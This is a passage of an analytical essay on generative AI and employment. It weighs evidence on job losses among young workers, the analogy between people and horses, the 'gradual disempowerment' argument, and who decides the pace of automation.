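The evidence so far is mixed, and the clearest signs of harm are among young people. A team led by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson used American payroll records to compare jobs where AI can do much of the work with jobs where it can't. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) gives the team's earlier estimate, a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) reports that the team revised its results in August 2026 and now puts the gap at 19%. It also cites a Census Bureau paper by Lee Tucker that found a 12.4% decline among workers aged 22 to 24.

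AI may not have caused all of this. Tucker attributes up to a quarter of the decline to monetary policy, and the gap Brynjolfsson found shrinks after adjusting for education and partly predates generative AI. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) also dates the start of the deterioration to before the chatbot's release. In Denmark, young people's employment fell in exposed jobs too, but the fall wasn't concentrated in workplaces that encouraged the use of AI, which is a good reason to doubt that AI was the main cause there. Meng and Chen report that young workers in the same kinds of jobs had similar relative declines around the 2001 and 2008 recessions.

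Most studies of workers of all ages have found no clear fall in employment. Meng and Chen argue that this is less reassuring than it sounds, because the effect would be small enough to miss even if employers had turned every hour saved by generative AI into job cuts. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, employed Americans spent only about 4% to 6% of their working hours using it, and said it saved them roughly 2% of their hours.

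Meng and Chen tested this by re-estimating two published comparisons with US survey data. In one, each hour spent using AI saved about 0.36 hours of work, and the data were compatible with an employment loss of up to 0.39 on the same scale. The survey therefore can't show whether employers converted all of the savings into job losses. The calculation assumes that people use AI most in the jobs that researchers classify as most exposed, and Meng and Chen chose some of their methods after seeing the results.

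Changes are clearer in some narrower markets. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research on freelancers which found that, after ChatGPT's release, demand fell sharply for skills AI can substitute for, such as writing and translation, while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24%.

These results don't fit the story that AI harms people because they resist it. If reluctance were the main problem, older workers set in their ways should have lost the most. In the American data, however, employment in exposed jobs held steady or rose for older workers and fell for people in their early twenties, who aren't known for avoiding new technology. When employers hire fewer beginners, applicants can miss out even if they are willing to use AI.

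The pattern is also the reverse of what happened to the telephone operators, where older workers lost the most and the next generation found other jobs. Today's young workers may find new kinds of work too, but it is too early to know.

### Are people like horses?

Some people go further and claim that human labor as a whole is now the incumbent and AI the entrant. They often compare people to horses. In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief predicted that people would become less important in production, as horses did when farmers bought tractors.

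The economic historian Gregory Clark reports in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that England had 3.25 million working horses in 1901, long after the invention of the steam engine, because railways and growing cities had created more short-distance hauling for horses. Then motor vehicles took over that work too, and by 1924 there were fewer than two million. Clark points out that there was always some wage at which all the horses could have kept working, but it was too low to pay for their feed.

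Comparative advantage, an economic principle often cited as grounds for optimism, implies that people can still find paid work even if machines are better at everything, but not that they can live on the wages. People can find work because machines will concentrate on what they do best. Suppose an hour of computing could do an hour of a bookkeeper's work or earn $500 designing drugs. If computing is scarce, its owner will use it to design drugs and leave the bookkeeping to a person, who might earn $30 an hour. If computing becomes so plentiful that an extra hour costs $1, nobody will pay a bookkeeper much more than $1 for the same work.

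The horse comparison also has serious weaknesses. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee set out several in a 2015 essay, *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* People often want other people to perform a service, as with sport or care for the dying. People can also own shares in the machines, and they can vote. Horses could do neither, and their owners decided how many of them to breed. People can also learn new jobs. When cars replaced horses, car makers still needed some of the carriage makers' skills.

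Voting and ownership are probably the most important of these differences, because the ability to learn protects people only while there are jobs that AI can't do more cheaply. Voting and ownership would have to protect people who own little and whose labor nobody needs, and whether they would is a political question.

The comparison with horses doesn't support the advice to adapt. Complacency was not why horses lost their work to tractors, and they could not have kept it by adapting. If people are in the same position, retraining might help some of them for a while, but it can't work for everyone.

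### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) develop the political argument in detail. They argue that people could lose control of their future as AI gradually replaces them in the economy, culture and government. This could happen without the sudden takeover by a machine with its own goals that many warnings about AI describe.

The argument starts from the fact that economies and states serve people fairly well at present. This is partly because people deliberately steer them, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people. About 60% of American national income goes to workers, who spend it on what they want, which gives companies a reason to make those things. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI does the work, companies and governments have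 less reason to serve people, and voting may also become less effective.

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the change. They expect companies that insist on close human oversight to be at "a significant competitive disadvantage", and countries that rely on people for defense or economic planning to fall behind in the same way. They write that those who resist "will eventually be displaced by those who do not."

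That sentence is close to an ordinary disruption story and has the same weakness. Slow incumbents have often lasted for decades, especially when they owned something that customers still needed. "Eventually" could mean a very long time, which would give people time to respond. But the argument still works even if some slow firms survive, as long as firms that hand more decisions to AI tend to grow faster than the rest.

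The argument would also work if no incumbent failed. If every large company adopted AI successfully and kept its position, as AT&T did with its switches, people would still lose their wages and bargaining power. In a disruption story, adapting saves the firm, but in this argument firms harm people by adapting.

The claim that institutions neglect people they don't need also doesn't depend on corporate history. Kulveit and colleagues support it with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens. Such governments have less need to respond to their citizens. The evidence is suggestive but has exceptions. Norway was an established democracy before it found oil and has remained one, though it still taxes its citizens heavily. The most important uncertainty in the argument is how well long-standing institutions would hold up if a state needed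 neither its citizens' taxes nor their labor, and no past case comes close to testing this.

Redistribution might not solve the problem. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and the state supported everyone else, people could be comfortable and still have little power over the government that paid them. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this.

Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios describe a society sliding toward catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička expects people to organize and fight over AI well before it replaces them, and thinks that conflict could slow, reverse or redirect the change. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion,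 and that AI could help governments predict and suppress protest. Still, Jedlička is right that they give much more attention to the forces that speed the process up than to those that might stop it.

Jedlička also emphasizes that beliefs about a technology can change its effects. A rumor that a bank is failing can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. "Adapt or die" could work similarly. If every executive believes that slow firms will die, they will all hurry, and each will take the others' hurry as evidence that the belief was right.

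### Will organizations slow AI down?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect slower change. They think AI's abilities will keep improving quickly, but that AI will transform society only as fast as people and organizations change. Their example is medicine, where AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials will still take years unless someone finds a better way to run them.

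They disagree with people who treat such obstacles as a reason to relax, and with those who want to preserve existing institutions as they are. They think slowing change can provide time, but becomes harmful when the goal is to keep things the same. They would use the time to reform institutions and make society more resilient.

Kulveit and colleagues could accept nearly all of this and still expect people to lose power, only later. The two sides disagree more about whether competition will remove the obstacles. Some obstacles are inside a firm, such as managers who want to approve every decision, and these may not last because a competitor without such managers could undercut the firm. Others apply to every firm in a market, such as the trials that the law requires of all drug companies, so no company can gain an advantage by skipping them.

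Kapoor and colleagues' case is therefore stronger in medicine, law and aviation than in advertising or software. The case would look weaker if companies that had removed most human oversight began taking large shares of ordinary markets from companies that kept it. Researchers could check this industry by industry, and we would learn more from that than from further argument about Kodak.

### Who chooses the pace?

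In many cases somebody chooses the speed of change, although "adapt or die" treats it as a fact to which everyone else must adjust. AT&T faced little competition and could decide when each town would switch to dial telephones. One Massachusetts town switched in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, kept its operators until March 1939. The operators in Lowell had 14 more years of work as a result, but nobody consulted the operators in either town about the timing.

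How much people lose when their jobs disappear can depend heavily on timing. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter estimated in 2011 that American men with at least three years in a job lost the equivalent of 1.4 years' earnings over the long run if a mass layoff came when unemployment was below 6%, and 2.8 years' earnings if it was above 8%. Spreading layoffs out or avoiding a recession could therefore prevent much of the harm, even if the same jobs eventually disappeared.

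One reply is that competition removes this choice. A company that delays automation to protect its staff may lose its customers and then have to dismiss everyone. A country that slows AI down may fall behind a rival industrially or militarily. The reply is strong for a single firm in a competitive market, but weaker for a government, which can impose the same rule on all the firms it regulates, as governments did when they limited working hours. It is strong again between countries, unless they can reach an agreement and check that the others are keeping it.

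But even a country that can't choose the pace of change can decide who pays for it. In May 2012, the Department of Labor's *Certification Regarding Eligibility To Apply for Worker Adjustment Assistance* made workers at Kodak's color paper testing lab in Rochester eligible for federal help, which could include retraining and extended income support. The program covered only people who had lost work because of foreign trade, so someone who lost the same job to a machine in Rochester would not have qualified. Congress let the program lapse in 2022, and the department has not been able to certify new groups of workers since.
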